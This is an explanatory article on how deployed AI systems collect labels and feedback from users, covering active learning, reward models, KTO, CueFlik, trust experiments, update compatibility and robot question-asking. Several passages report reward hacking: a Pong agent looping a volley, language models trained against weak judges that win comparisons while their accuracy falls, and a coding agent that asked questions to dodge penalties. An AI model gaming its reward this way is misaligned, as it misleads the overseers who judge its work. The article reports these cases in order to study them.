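# How deployed AI systems ask their users for labels, and what can go wrong

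## How a system in use learns from the people who use it

Many machine-learning models learn from examples to which a person has attached the right answer, called a label. For instance, a person might label an email as spam, a photograph as showing a dog, or one reply as better than another. Developers usually pay people to supply labels before releasing a product, but some products keep collecting them from users afterwards. An email service counts a click on "report spam" as a label. A chatbot puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, or shows two answers and asks which is better. When the developer trains the model on these labels, users are helping to train it, though they may not realise it.

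Active learning is the research field that studies how to ask such questions. The term means training in which the model, or a rule attached to it, chooses the examples that people label. Each request to a person for a label, a rating or a choice is called a query. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the field's central hypothesis that a learning algorithm will do better with less training if it picks its own data. This matters most where labels are slow or expensive to produce. Settles cites speech recognition, where marking up the words in a recording can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking up the individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long.

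In a product, the loop runs like this:

1. A rule scores the unlabelled examples and selects one, or a batch.
2. The system shows the example to a person and puts the question.
3. The person answers, and the answer joins the training data as a label.
4. The developer, or an automatic process, updates the model on the enlarged data.
5. The updated model goes into use, and its predictions feed the next round of selection.

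The textbook cycle returns to the first step after the fourth. A product has a fifth step, which changes the problem because the people who answered are then affected by the result.

A system can choose which examples to have labelled from a large unlabelled stock, ranked from most to least useful, or from a stream, deciding about each example as it arrives. Early researchers also let the algorithm invent examples. According to Settles, Lang and Baum tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters, but many of the images were hybrid shapes that no human labeller could recognise as a character.

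### Choosing what to ask

The commonest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example whose label the model predicts least firmly. A standard measure of this is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x)

Here x is the example, the sum runs over every possible label y, and P(y | x) is the probability the model gives that label. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly.

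A spam filter gives three new messages spam probabilities of 0.98, 0.70 and 0.52. The entropy for the first message is about 0.14 bits, with 0.03 from the spam term and 0.11 from the not-spam term. The entropy is about 0.88 bits for the second message and 0.999 for the third. The filter asks the user about the third message because its entropy is highest. With only two labels, this rule always picks the message with a probability closest to 0.5, so the filter could skip the logarithms. Entropy is more useful when there are several labels, such as work, family, newsletters and spam.

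On a clean task, uncertainty sampling can produce a more accurate model from the same number of labels. Settles describes a classifier that had to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random selection. But the rule depends on the model's own probabilities, so it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. If a filter gives a genuine message from the user's bank a 0.98 probability of being spam, the entropy is low and the user is never asked about it. A good selection rule therefore has to divide its queries between examples the model is uncertain about and examples unlike those already labelled. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) lists this trade-off among the main difficulties in designing a selection rule.

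### How an answer changes a chatbot

When a user labels an email, the labeled email is already a training example for the filter. A chatbot is harder to train this way because a rating of one reply has to change its replies to other prompts, which nobody has rated. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would judge an output and gives it a score, called the reward signal.

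Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the approach on Atari games and simulated robots, and developers later carried it over to language models. People watched two clips, one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model then gave each clip a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, turned two scores into a probability:

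P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When a person chooses A, the correction is large if the model gave A a 27% chance and small if it gave A a 73% chance.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a choice between two bad answers teaches the reward model which is less bad, but not whether either was good. Single ratings do carry that information, and a developer can fit a reward model to them too, for instance by having it predict the probability of a thumbs-up. But people use rating scales unevenly. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons largely because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

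Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning uses it to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot near its starting point, so that it does not drift into odd text that happens to score well. The method needs little human feedback; in the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the software did.

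The system is trained to maximize a score that only predicts what people want, which leaves it open to reward hacking, or scoring well on the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Christiano and colleagues saw this in a side test where all the judgements were collected at the start of training and came from a program that knew the game's true score, rather than from people. In Pong, the trained system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Their remedy was to keep collecting judgements as the behaviour changed, which is also one of the better arguments for learning from users after release.

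Language models do this too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models against several automatic judges. With the weakest judge, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with their own earlier versions while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten points, so the win rate alone would have made the models seem to be improving.

A developer can also do without the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot straight from pairs of answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, went a step further and dropped the pairs. Their method, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, needs only single answers with a mark of desirable or undesirable, which is the form in which thumbs arrive. In outline, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

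- for an upvoted answer, λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- for a downvoted answer, λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

KTO computes r from the chatbot itself, as the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is than it was under the starting model. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the chatbot has drifted overall, σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley-Terry, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training pushes upvoted answers above the reference point and downvoted ones below it. A crude change that raises r for all answers also raises z₀, so it gains nothing. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of upvotes and downvotes. If there were one upvote for every ten downvotes, Ethayarajh and colleagues would weight the upvotes 10 to 15 times as heavily as the downvotes. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, still describes KTO in the same terms and says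 it matches or beats DPO without paired data.

It is less certain how far that result applies to thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in a live product, because the KTO experiments used research datasets, mostly made by splitting preference pairs into one "desirable" and one "undesirable" answer. Because the curve flattens, a vote that clashes badly with the model's current behaviour has little effect on it. This helps when the vote was a mistake, but it can also keep the model from learning something difficult and correct. When users contradict each other, the default settings favour the majority of those who voted, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this may fit the model to an unrepresentative part of the population.

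### Does choosing the comparisons help?

The case for selecting queries is fairly solid for spam filters and similar systems but disputed for chatbots. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and sent people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked less well than picking clips at random.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about which pairs of answers to send for labeling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends near-ties, on the ground that they are the most ambiguous and so the most informative. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its system gathers answers to each prompt from 30 language models, predicts each answer's quality with a margin of error, and sends out a pair with a wide predicted gap in quality. It then retrains the reward model and moves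 on to the next batch. The paper reports results as good as or better than those of fixed selection methods with as little as one sixth of the labels. Both approaches can be reasonable, since labeling a near-tie reduces the reward model's uncertainty, while a wide gap gives the chatbot a clearer contrast to learn from.

Oh and colleagues, however, found that selection had almost no advantage over random pairs, though it took about 20 times as long per round. Their rule chose prompts by entropy and then favoured wide gaps, as the rule of Melikidze and colleagues did, so that preference alone cannot explain why the results differ. A likelier explanation is where the answers came from. Oh and colleagues drew every candidate from the model in training, and they suspect that such a pool is informative enough for random picks to do well. Choosing carefully has more to offer when the pool comes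 from 30 models of very uneven quality. Selection did help a two-billion-parameter model by keeping it from collapsing in some runs. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model above seven billion parameters.

Both teams used AI judges in place of people, which is sensible for a controlled experiment but leaves out the effect of users getting bored or closing the window. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, argues that a system should choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, because annotators differ in reliability. A firm with a paid workforce can do that, but a consumer product mostly relies on whichever users answer.

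### Users are not oracles

Most of this work relies on the oracle assumption, which is that a person answers every query correctly, willingly and in the same way each time. In 2010, Settles listed it among the assumptions that fail in practice. Herde and colleagues formally define the oracle as an annotator who gives the true label with probability 1 at every step, then catalogue how real annotators differ. Real annotators make mistakes, get tired, refuse hard questions and occasionally answer with malice. Even instructed contractors fell short in some of the 2017 robot tasks, where human feedback ranged from half as efficient as a perfect simulated labeller's to equally efficient.

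Uncertainty sampling makes the problem worse in one respect. Some examples are hard for both people and machines, so the examples a model is least sure about are often ones that people are unsure about too. The standard remedy is to ask several people and compare their answers. This works for pictures of dogs, but it works badly for a private conversation with a chatbot, where only the user knows whether the answer solved their problem.

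The best-known objection to the assumption appears in *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), under the heading "Users Are People, Not Oracles". The paper cites studies of a robot and a film recommender in which people came to resent a steady stream of questions. It also describes studies in which people gave feedback willingly but meant something different by it than the algorithm was built to assume. People who trained a simulated cook with rewards also rewarded objects it had not touched yet, such as an empty bowl, to hint at what it should do next. The algorithm was designed to treat every reward as feedback on what the cook had already done.

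People also give more praise than criticism, which can ruin the training. In one experiment, users taught a simulated frog to reach water, and the session ended when it got there. If wandering typically brings positive total reward, an algorithm that maximizes long-term reward gets the most by never reaching the water. Many such algorithms did learn to avoid it, though no user was careless or hostile. Amershi and colleagues chose their cases to make an argument, and all of them predate modern chatbots, so the cases show that these failures happen, but not how often.

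Users of a finished product are less like an oracle, or ideal labeler, than hired annotators are. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a short written description of each task, then asked them for several hundred to several thousand comparisons. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Users get no pay and usually no instructions, so one person's thumbs-down may mean "false", another's "too long", and a third's "I didn't like hearing that". Amershi and colleagues, citing earlier research, argue that people put effort into teaching a system only when they expect the benefit to exceed the trouble. On the film site MovieLens, users who learned how valuable their ratings were to other members rated more films.

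Users also choose whether to give feedback, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people read a chatbot's answer and 600 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 6% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the log will contain 12 positive votes and 24 negative ones, even though most readers liked the answer. These numbers are invented, but any difference between the two groups' voting rates will bias the record, and collecting more votes will not correct it.

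Finally, users have a stake in the outcome, whereas a contractor who picks the worse clip loses nothing. Users may take more care because they will keep using the product, but they may also reward whatever is pleasant in the moment, or want the model to behave badly.

### What counts as an answer, and how soon it matters

Everything so far concerns explicit feedback, which is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a spam flag, a star rating or a chosen answer. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from behaviour. If a programmer keeps the code that a model wrote, the developer may count that as approval, and if the programmer deletes it, as disapproval. Implicit feedback is plentiful, takes no extra effort from the user and includes people who never give explicit feedback. But it relies on guessing why the user acted. The programmer may have deleted good code because the plan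 changed, or kept bad code because nobody had run it yet.

Systems also differ in how fast an answer takes effect. Amershi and colleagues reserve the term interactive machine learning for systems with rapid, focused and incremental updates, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect, and by a small amount. Their early example is Crayons, a 2003 tool in which people brushed over parts of an image to mark foreground and background. The program redrew its division of the image after each round, and users went straight to the areas that were still wrong. CueFlik, an image classifier that people train by example, is another such system, and recommender systems that respond promptly to a "like" come close.

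A chatbot rating normally takes longer to change the model. The developer combines it with many other people's ratings in a dataset, uses the dataset in a training run hours or months later, and then releases a new checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model's weights. (A chatbot may change its tone within a conversation after a complaint, but the complaint is then just part of the text it is working from, and the weights don't change.) The delay removes the correction that made Crayons work. A user who pressed the wrong button, or whose vote taught something unintended, sees no immediate effect and so has no reason to take the vote back. When the effect does arrive, it reaches all users.

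Active learning requires a rule that chooses which examples are worth labeling. A thumbs button has no such rule, since it appears under every answer, including those from which the developer has nothing left to learn. Many deployed systems, including ChatGPT with its thumbs ratings, are therefore active learners only in the loose sense that people's feedback changes the model, which then produces the next things people judge. Users decide which answers get labels by clicking when an answer pleases or annoys them enough, whereas uncertainty sampling would request labels where the model's predictions are weakest.

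## CueFlik: showing users how their labels change the model

CueFlik was an image-search tool that researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research built in the late 2000s. The software chose which pictures to display, and the user chose which of those to label. They thus shared the choice of what to label, which a thumbs button leaves to users and uncertainty sampling leaves to the algorithm. CueFlik re-sorted the pictures after every label, so users could see how each label changed the model, which people who rate a chatbot can't do.

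The tool was meant for searches that are hard to describe in keywords. Someone who searches for "stereo" and wants only product photos can mark a few of them as matches and a few other pictures as non-matches. CueFlik learns a rule from these examples and uses it to re-rank up to 1,000 results. The user can then save the rule and apply it to other searches, such as "phone" or "car".

The rule compares pictures by colour, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture. The distance between two pictures is a weighted sum of their differences on these features, and training sets the weights so that pictures with the same label lie close together and the examples as a whole lie far apart. If the matches are all mostly yellow and have nothing else in common, and the non-matches are not yellow, hue gets a large weight. Each new picture then gets a score:

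score = 1 − d₊ / (d₊ + d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance to the nearest match and d₋ the distance to the nearest non-match. A picture at distance 2 from its nearest match and 6 from its nearest non-match scores 0.75, and one equally far from both scores 0.5. Users typically give only a couple of dozen examples. These set all the weights, so a few odd labels can reorder the whole page.

*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) brings together three experiments on what such a tool should show users. CueFlik's visual features are crude by today's standards, but most of the findings are about the people doing the labelling.

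### Which pictures to show

*CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) compared two ways of showing users what a rule has learned. One layout showed the whole ranking, and the other showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. The study gave 12 volunteers ten target pictures on paper and two and a half minutes to train a rule that would rank those pictures near the top. The targets did not appear in the results, so the volunteers could not label them or check their position. Each layout came in three versions. One put the pictures with the most uncertain classifications in a separate pane, one mixed them in with the others, and one left them out. Every volunteer used all six screens.

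People trained better rules, from fewer examples and in less time, when the screen showed only the best and worst matches. The evidence that the rules were better is fairly thin. With 12 people, a difference in quality that large would turn up by chance about four times in 100 if the layout had no effect.

People did worse when they could see the full ranking. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that it drew attention to the pictures in the middle, where users found small mistakes and kept adding examples to fix them. Those pictures were hard to rank because something about them did not fit the features CueFlik could use. If two borderline product photos happen to have reddish backgrounds, for example, labelling them can lead CueFlik to give weight to redness, which has nothing to do with being a product photo. The screen that showed only the best and worst matches let people stop once the rule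 was mostly right.

This is a difficulty for uncertainty sampling, which shows users pictures from exactly that middle region. In the experiment, adding the uncertain pictures had no significant effect on the quality of the rules, and putting them in a separate pane made people slower than mixing them in. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest benefit, and the explanation about the middle region is a conjecture that the experiment did not test separately. Still, the result gives designers little reason to assume that the most informative query for the algorithm is also the most useful one to ask a person.

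The top matches on the best-and-worst screen look very like pictures the user has already labelled, so labelling them teaches the model little. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) kept the number of pictures at 42 likely matches and 42 likely non-matches but changed how the software picked them. Their basic "overview" picked pictures one at a time, each as different as possible from those already picked and as typical as possible of the rest. Another version spread the pictures along the main ways in which they varied. Both versions came with and without near neighbours of the chosen pictures.

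Twenty people trained two rules on each of the five screens, with up to four minutes per rule. The results below combine the four overviews. Rank is the average position of the target pictures among roughly 1,000 results, so lower is better. The best point is when the rule first came within 5% of its best score.

| | Best and worst matches | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at the best point | 149 | 128 |
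| Time to reach it | 120 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Further time spent training | 56 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Final rank | 223 | 178 |

The overviews produced better rules, both at the best point and at the end. The difference in time to reach the best point was too small to be reliable. Variety probably explains the improvement. Near neighbours filled part of the screen with pictures that looked alike, and overviews that included them ended at a worse average rank (197) than overviews without them (159).

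More surprisingly, people who had the overviews spent nearly half the session (89 of 197 seconds) on training after the rule had reached its best point, and on average this training made the rule worse. One participant noticed that "as I kept going it did worse". The varied pictures that helped people choose good examples may also have made it harder to judge whether the rule was good enough, because they included more awkward cases.

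### Going back to an earlier version

People who noticed the decline often had no way to get the better rule back. *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010) reported the third experiment, in which people could remove an example, undo and redo, or click on an earlier version of the model to restore it. The experiment also tested a history panel, which showed the top pictures for each recent version and a graph of the software's estimate of each version's reliability.

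Amershi and colleagues report in their 2011 summary that people used revision in 68% of the tasks where it was available, and reached better final models with it in the same amount of time. The 2010 paper claims this improvement only for difficult concepts, a limit missing from the summary. With undo, a user can try a label, look at the new ranking and take the label back if the results get worse. This lets users judge a label by its effect on the results, which is closer to what they care about than the usual question of what a picture shows. One participant compared working without revision to typing without a backspace key.

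People who had the history panel spent more time and took more actions, but their models were no better. The problem seems to have been the graph, which several design guides would have recommended. Users tried to make it go up instead of looking at the pictures.

The graph used leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets aside each labelled picture in turn, trains the model on the others and checks whether it labels the missing picture correctly. This is a standard test, but here users chose the test pictures themselves. Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 labelled pictures right, an estimated accuracy of 80%. If the user then labels ten near-copies of pictures the model already gets right, it will probably get those right too. The estimate would rise to 18 out of 20, or 90%, although the search results had barely changed. A user who labels pictures this way to maximise the estimate is doing something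 much like reward hacking.

Even with undo, people kept training past the best point. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that training has no natural end, unlike designing a machine part, which is finished when the part is fully specified. They add that models respond to labels in ways users do not expect, and that users who do not notice that their labels are inconsistent blame the system for the resulting poor model.

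Dudley and Kristensson draw six principles from earlier research. Designers should:

- make the goals and limits of the task explicit
- help users understand how certain the model is
- capture what users intend, and not just what they enter
- represent the data effectively
- make good use of interaction
- keep users engaged.

Few designers would object to any of these principles, but they are harder to follow. CueFlik's graph was a reasonable attempt to follow the second, but it distracted people from the first.

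Undo is also much easier to offer when each user has their own model. Someone whose vote helped train a shared chatbot can't return to last week's version. The developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but that changes the chatbot for everyone who uses it.

### Whether asking for corrections lowers trust

CueFlik's users came to correct it, because they were building something for themselves. In most products, people come to do something else, and the developer asks them for corrections along the way. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, cite earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct its errors, which gives some reason to expect users to like being asked. But willingness to use a system is not the same as trust in it, and Honeycutt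 and colleagues' own experiments suggest that correcting a system lowers people's trust in it.

The same three researchers had first found the problem six years earlier, in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). They used a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in images. Some participants corrected the boxes and others did not. The researchers simulated the program's updates, so they could control whether its accuracy improved. Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy had improved.

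One explanation is that correcting a box makes people look closely at mistakes they might otherwise pass over. Here, that closer attention made their estimates too low instead of more accurate. Another possibility is that people who correct a system expect it to improve, and rate it lower out of disappointment when they see no improvement.

Honeycutt and colleagues tested the second explanation in the first experiment of their 2026 study. They led some participants to believe that the program was updating in response to their feedback, when it never changed. This belief had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. But people who adjusted the boxes trusted the program less and rated it less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. These results fit the first explanation better but do not prove it.

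Two further experiments used passages of text instead of images. The program guessed each passage's topic, and participants adjusted a list of the words most relevant to that topic. Detailed feedback now had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues argue that the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so participants may have felt they were adapting the program to their own way of thinking instead of fixing its mistakes. This is plausible, but the task also changed from images to text, so it's hard to be sure which change mattered.

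The program's accuracy did not change over time, but participants in the image experiment thought it was falling and participants in the text experiments thought it was rising. A developer therefore can't rely on users' impressions to tell whether an update has improved a model.

None of these experiments involved a language model. A thumbs-down is more like marking an answer wrong than redrawing a box, and people disagree about what makes a good chatbot answer, so the loss of trust may well be smaller with chatbots. Asking users to correct factual errors line by line seems more likely to reduce their trust.

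### Updates that move the errors

Users also need to know which of a model's answers to trust. If they know where it tends to go wrong, they can check those answers and accept the rest, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If she keeps relying on it for them, she may make worse decisions than she did with the old version.

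Bansal and colleagues tested this in an online game with paid workers. A simulated assistant judged whether objects were defective, and the player either accepted its answer or used a check that was always correct. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and checking earned nothing. The assistant started out 80% accurate, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%.

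A small example with the same payments shows what can happen. Take 100 objects, of which 20 are blue squares, and suppose the assistant is wrong about all the blue squares and right about everything else. A player who has worked this out checks the blue squares and accepts the other 80 answers, earning $3.20. Now update the assistant so that it makes only 15 errors, and suppose the player carries on as before:

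| Assistant | Accuracy | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | $3.20 |
| After, with all 15 errors still on blue squares | 85% | $3.20 |
| After, with all 15 errors on other objects | 85% | $0.20 |

In the last row, the player accepts 65 right answers, which earn $2.60, and 15 wrong ones, which cost $2.40. The player also wastes 20 checks on blue squares that the assistant now gets right. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would earn $1.00, so knowing the old pattern is now worse than knowing no pattern.

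The results were similar in the real game. Players did better than before when the update kept to the old pattern and introduced no new errors. When it did introduce new errors, they did worse than players whose assistant had not been updated, because they had to learn the pattern again. Their results later levelled off. But the players saw immediately whether each decision was right, while a doctor may have to wait a month to find out whether a patient comes back, and would probably take much longer to notice the change.

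Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the example, the harmless update scores 80/80, or 1, and the harmful one scores 65/80, or about 0.81. The score counts all cases equally, but a few new errors among the patients a doctor no longer checks may matter more than many among those she still checks.

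Ordinary training does little to preserve compatibility. For three tasks (predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults), Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second model always performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. That increase in data is larger than in most product updates, so these figures may overstate the usual disruption.

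Their remedy is to add a penalty during training:

L_c = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss, which measures how wrong the new model is. D is the same loss counted only on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much weight D gets. With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but increasing compatibility further made the model noticeably less accurate. Training the new model to imitate the old one is a worse solution because it also preserves the old model's mistakes.

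When a product has many users, its developers can't easily tell which answers each user has learned to trust. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to fit the penalty to individual users. In one test, the "users" were groups of people in a dataset, such as husbands and unmarried people. Choosing a method for each group improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but the benefit ranged from about 4% for some groups to 60% for wives. Group data is also a poor substitute for knowing what a particular person has learned to check.

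### Telling users what has changed

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) include several items on systems that learn over time. Three of them apply directly here:

- **Update and adapt cautiously.** Limit changes that disrupt what the user is doing.
- **Convey the consequences of user actions.** Update immediately, or show how an action will affect the system's later behaviour.
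- **Notify users about changes.** Tell them when the system gains or updates a capability.

The work on compatibility supports the first item well, at least for systems whose errors follow a pattern people can learn. CueFlik supports the second, but it also suggests that a display of the model's progress can become a target in itself. The second item is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because a single vote usually has no visible effect. Users who read that their conversations may be used for training learn where their data goes, but not what their vote will do.

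For the third item, the content of the notice matters more than its existence. Honeycutt and colleagues found that merely believing a system was updating did not significantly change users' trust in it. The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example needs to know that the program has started making mistakes on elderly patients. A message that it is now 98% accurate would not help her, and might lead her to check it less often.

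A developer could find this out by running both versions on the same test cases and looking for groups where the new one makes errors the old one did not. That takes little more work than computing the compatibility score, as long as the test cases have right answers and the groups mean something to users. For a chatbot, neither condition is guaranteed. People ask it for almost anything, many requests have no single right answer, and an accuracy test may not detect a change in tone. Some updates to ChatGPT have come with no announcement. Even a developer that wanted to warn users would first have to find out which of their habits the new version had made unsafe.

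## A robot and a labelling tool: when to ask, and whether to show the model's guess

CueFlik's users could ignore the pictures it was uncertain about and label others. A robot that asks questions aloud is harder to ignore, and the person teaching it may get annoyed if it asks too often. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared four ways of timing questions from Simon, a humanoid upper body at the Georgia Institute of Technology with two arms and ears that light up.

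Twenty-four people taught Simon to recognise simple figures made of two paper shapes, one above the other. A "house", for example, was any pair with a pink triangle above a square, whatever the square's colour or the sizes of the pieces. The teacher laid out a pair and either told Simon whether it was a house or asked Simon, as a test. Teachers stopped when they thought Simon had learned the figure or was no longer improving. An experimenter checked what the robot saw and entered what people said to it, so camera and microphone errors did not affect the results.

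### How Simon chose what to ask

Simon kept a list of the rules that best fitted the labels so far. A pair has six features: the colour, shape and size of each piece. After one positive example, each feature either matters or doesn't, which leaves 2⁶, or 64, possible rules. Say the teacher shows a small pink triangle above a large green square and calls it a house. Simon can then ask about the same pair with a green triangle in place of the pink one. If the new pair is not a house, the top colour matters; otherwise it doesn't. Either answer removes half the rules, so six such questions, one per feature, leave a single rule. Counting the first example, seven labels are enough.

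Teachers who know the rule can do even better, using only five labels. After the first house, they can show a second that differs in all three features that don't matter, which cuts the list from 64 rules to eight. Three non-houses, each with one essential feature changed, then cut it to one. But the teacher has to keep track of which features have already varied.

Each person taught Simon four times, once with each version of the robot:

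- The silent version asked nothing.
- The constant version asked for a particular new pair after every label.
- The conditional version asked only if the last label had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of all possible pairs would teach it nothing.
- The invited version asked only when the teacher said "Simon, do you have any questions?"

Teachers were free to ignore the questions. Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, her doctoral thesis, gives the results in full. (She also describes a stricter rule for the conditional version, which had to receive two useless labels in a row before it asked.)

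| | Silent | Constant | Conditional | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who taught the exact rule, out of 24 | 6 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Average labels needed to do so | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Simon's final score | 77.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Teachers' estimate of its accuracy | 88.1% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 7 | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 6.04 |
| Who had control, from 1 (teacher) to 7 (Simon) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
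| How clearly teachers felt they knew what Simon had learned, from 1 to 7 | 4.08 | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.17 |

The final score is F1, which combines the share of true examples that Simon recognised with the share of its accepted pairs that were true examples.

Simon learned much better when it asked questions, and their timing made no significant difference to how well it learned. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since everyone taught the silent version first. Cakmak and colleagues also gave each version a different figure to learn, so an easier figure could have helped one version. Still, the constant version needed only 8.3 labels on average, close to the ideal of seven, and practice alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from six successes to 24.

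The questions did not significantly shorten the sessions, which averaged 6.8 minutes with the silent version and between 5.5 and 6.3 minutes with the others. Teachers of the silent version overestimated its accuracy by about ten points, so they tended to stop too soon. Teachers of the other versions underestimated accuracy by four to six points and kept going after Simon had learned the rule. Training for too long made CueFlik's rules worse, but with Simon it only wasted time, because further correct labels could not remove a correct rule from Simon's list.

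### What people disliked about constant questions

When Cakmak and colleagues asked people to choose between the conditional and invited versions, two thirds chose the invited one. They liked deciding when to hear a question. The other third found the conditional version more balanced and less work. Some people also complained that the conditional version's questions seemed to come at random. They could not see the condition that triggered them.

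The constant version got the sharpest complaints. People called it annoying and said it made them feel unnecessary. But they also rated it the easiest to teach, and the praise and the complaints were often about the same thing. One teacher liked it because "I didn't have to think", while another said it "turned my brain off". Simon picked every example, so teachers didn't have to plan what to show next. They only had to fetch a shape and say yes or no, and one reported losing track of what they were trying to teach.

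Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues later wrote that the stream of questions led to a decline in people's mental model of how the robot learned. The evidence for this decline is only a handful of comments. People rated their picture of what Simon knew as slightly clearer with the constant version than with the silent one, and about as clear as with the other two. They also estimated Simon's accuracy much more closely with the constant version than with the silent one. The comments may still be accurate, because a teacher can feel well informed by the robot's questions while no longer keeping any record of their own.

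For Simon this did little harm. The correct rule was on its list from the start, so a teacher who answered every question without thinking would still have taught it perfectly. Most models don't have this guarantee. A spam filter that confidently misfiles a message from the bank will never request a label for it, so a person has to notice the mistake. Someone who has got used to only answering questions seems less likely to notice.

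People answered a smaller share of the questions when there were fewer of them, contrary to what Cakmak and colleagues expected. They answered 79% of the constant version's questions, 69% of the conditional version's and 66% of the invited version's. The quality of the questions seems to explain this. Simon could ask for only one piece to change at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful pair, and the first taught it nothing. About 26% of the conditional version's questions were useless in this way, compared with 7% of the constant version's, because the conditional version often waited until few useful pairs were left. People refused most of the useless questions from both versions, but answered about 84% of the constant version's useful questions and 87% of the conditional version's.

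Useless questions were much more likely to go unanswered than frequent ones. Cakmak and colleagues suspect that teachers who start out in charge are reluctant to give up control later. They advise designers to avoid uninformative questions and to decide early who leads. Designers also need to check what the system gains by asking, since a coding agent from the company Cursor later learned to ask questions to avoid penalties.

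### What kind of question to ask

Simon's questions in 2010 all asked for a label. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three kinds of question that a robot might ask while learning a movement:

- In a label question, the robot makes the movement and asks whether it is right: "Can I pour cereal like this?"
- In a demonstration question, the robot moves to a starting position and asks the person to take over: "Can you show me how to add salt from here?"
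- In a feature question, the robot asks about one aspect of the task in general: "Can I pour at different heights?"

The first experiment examined what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve volunteers watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks with blocks and bins, then asked an experimenter questions and tried the tasks themselves. Each volunteer asked about 41 questions. On average, 82% were feature questions, 14% label questions and 4% demonstration questions. Most were yes/no questions, and people often held up an object or acted out a movement as they asked.

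In a second experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon asked two scripted questions about each skill.

| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for Simon to ask | 14.1 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Average time for the person to answer | 3.3 seconds | 24.1 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
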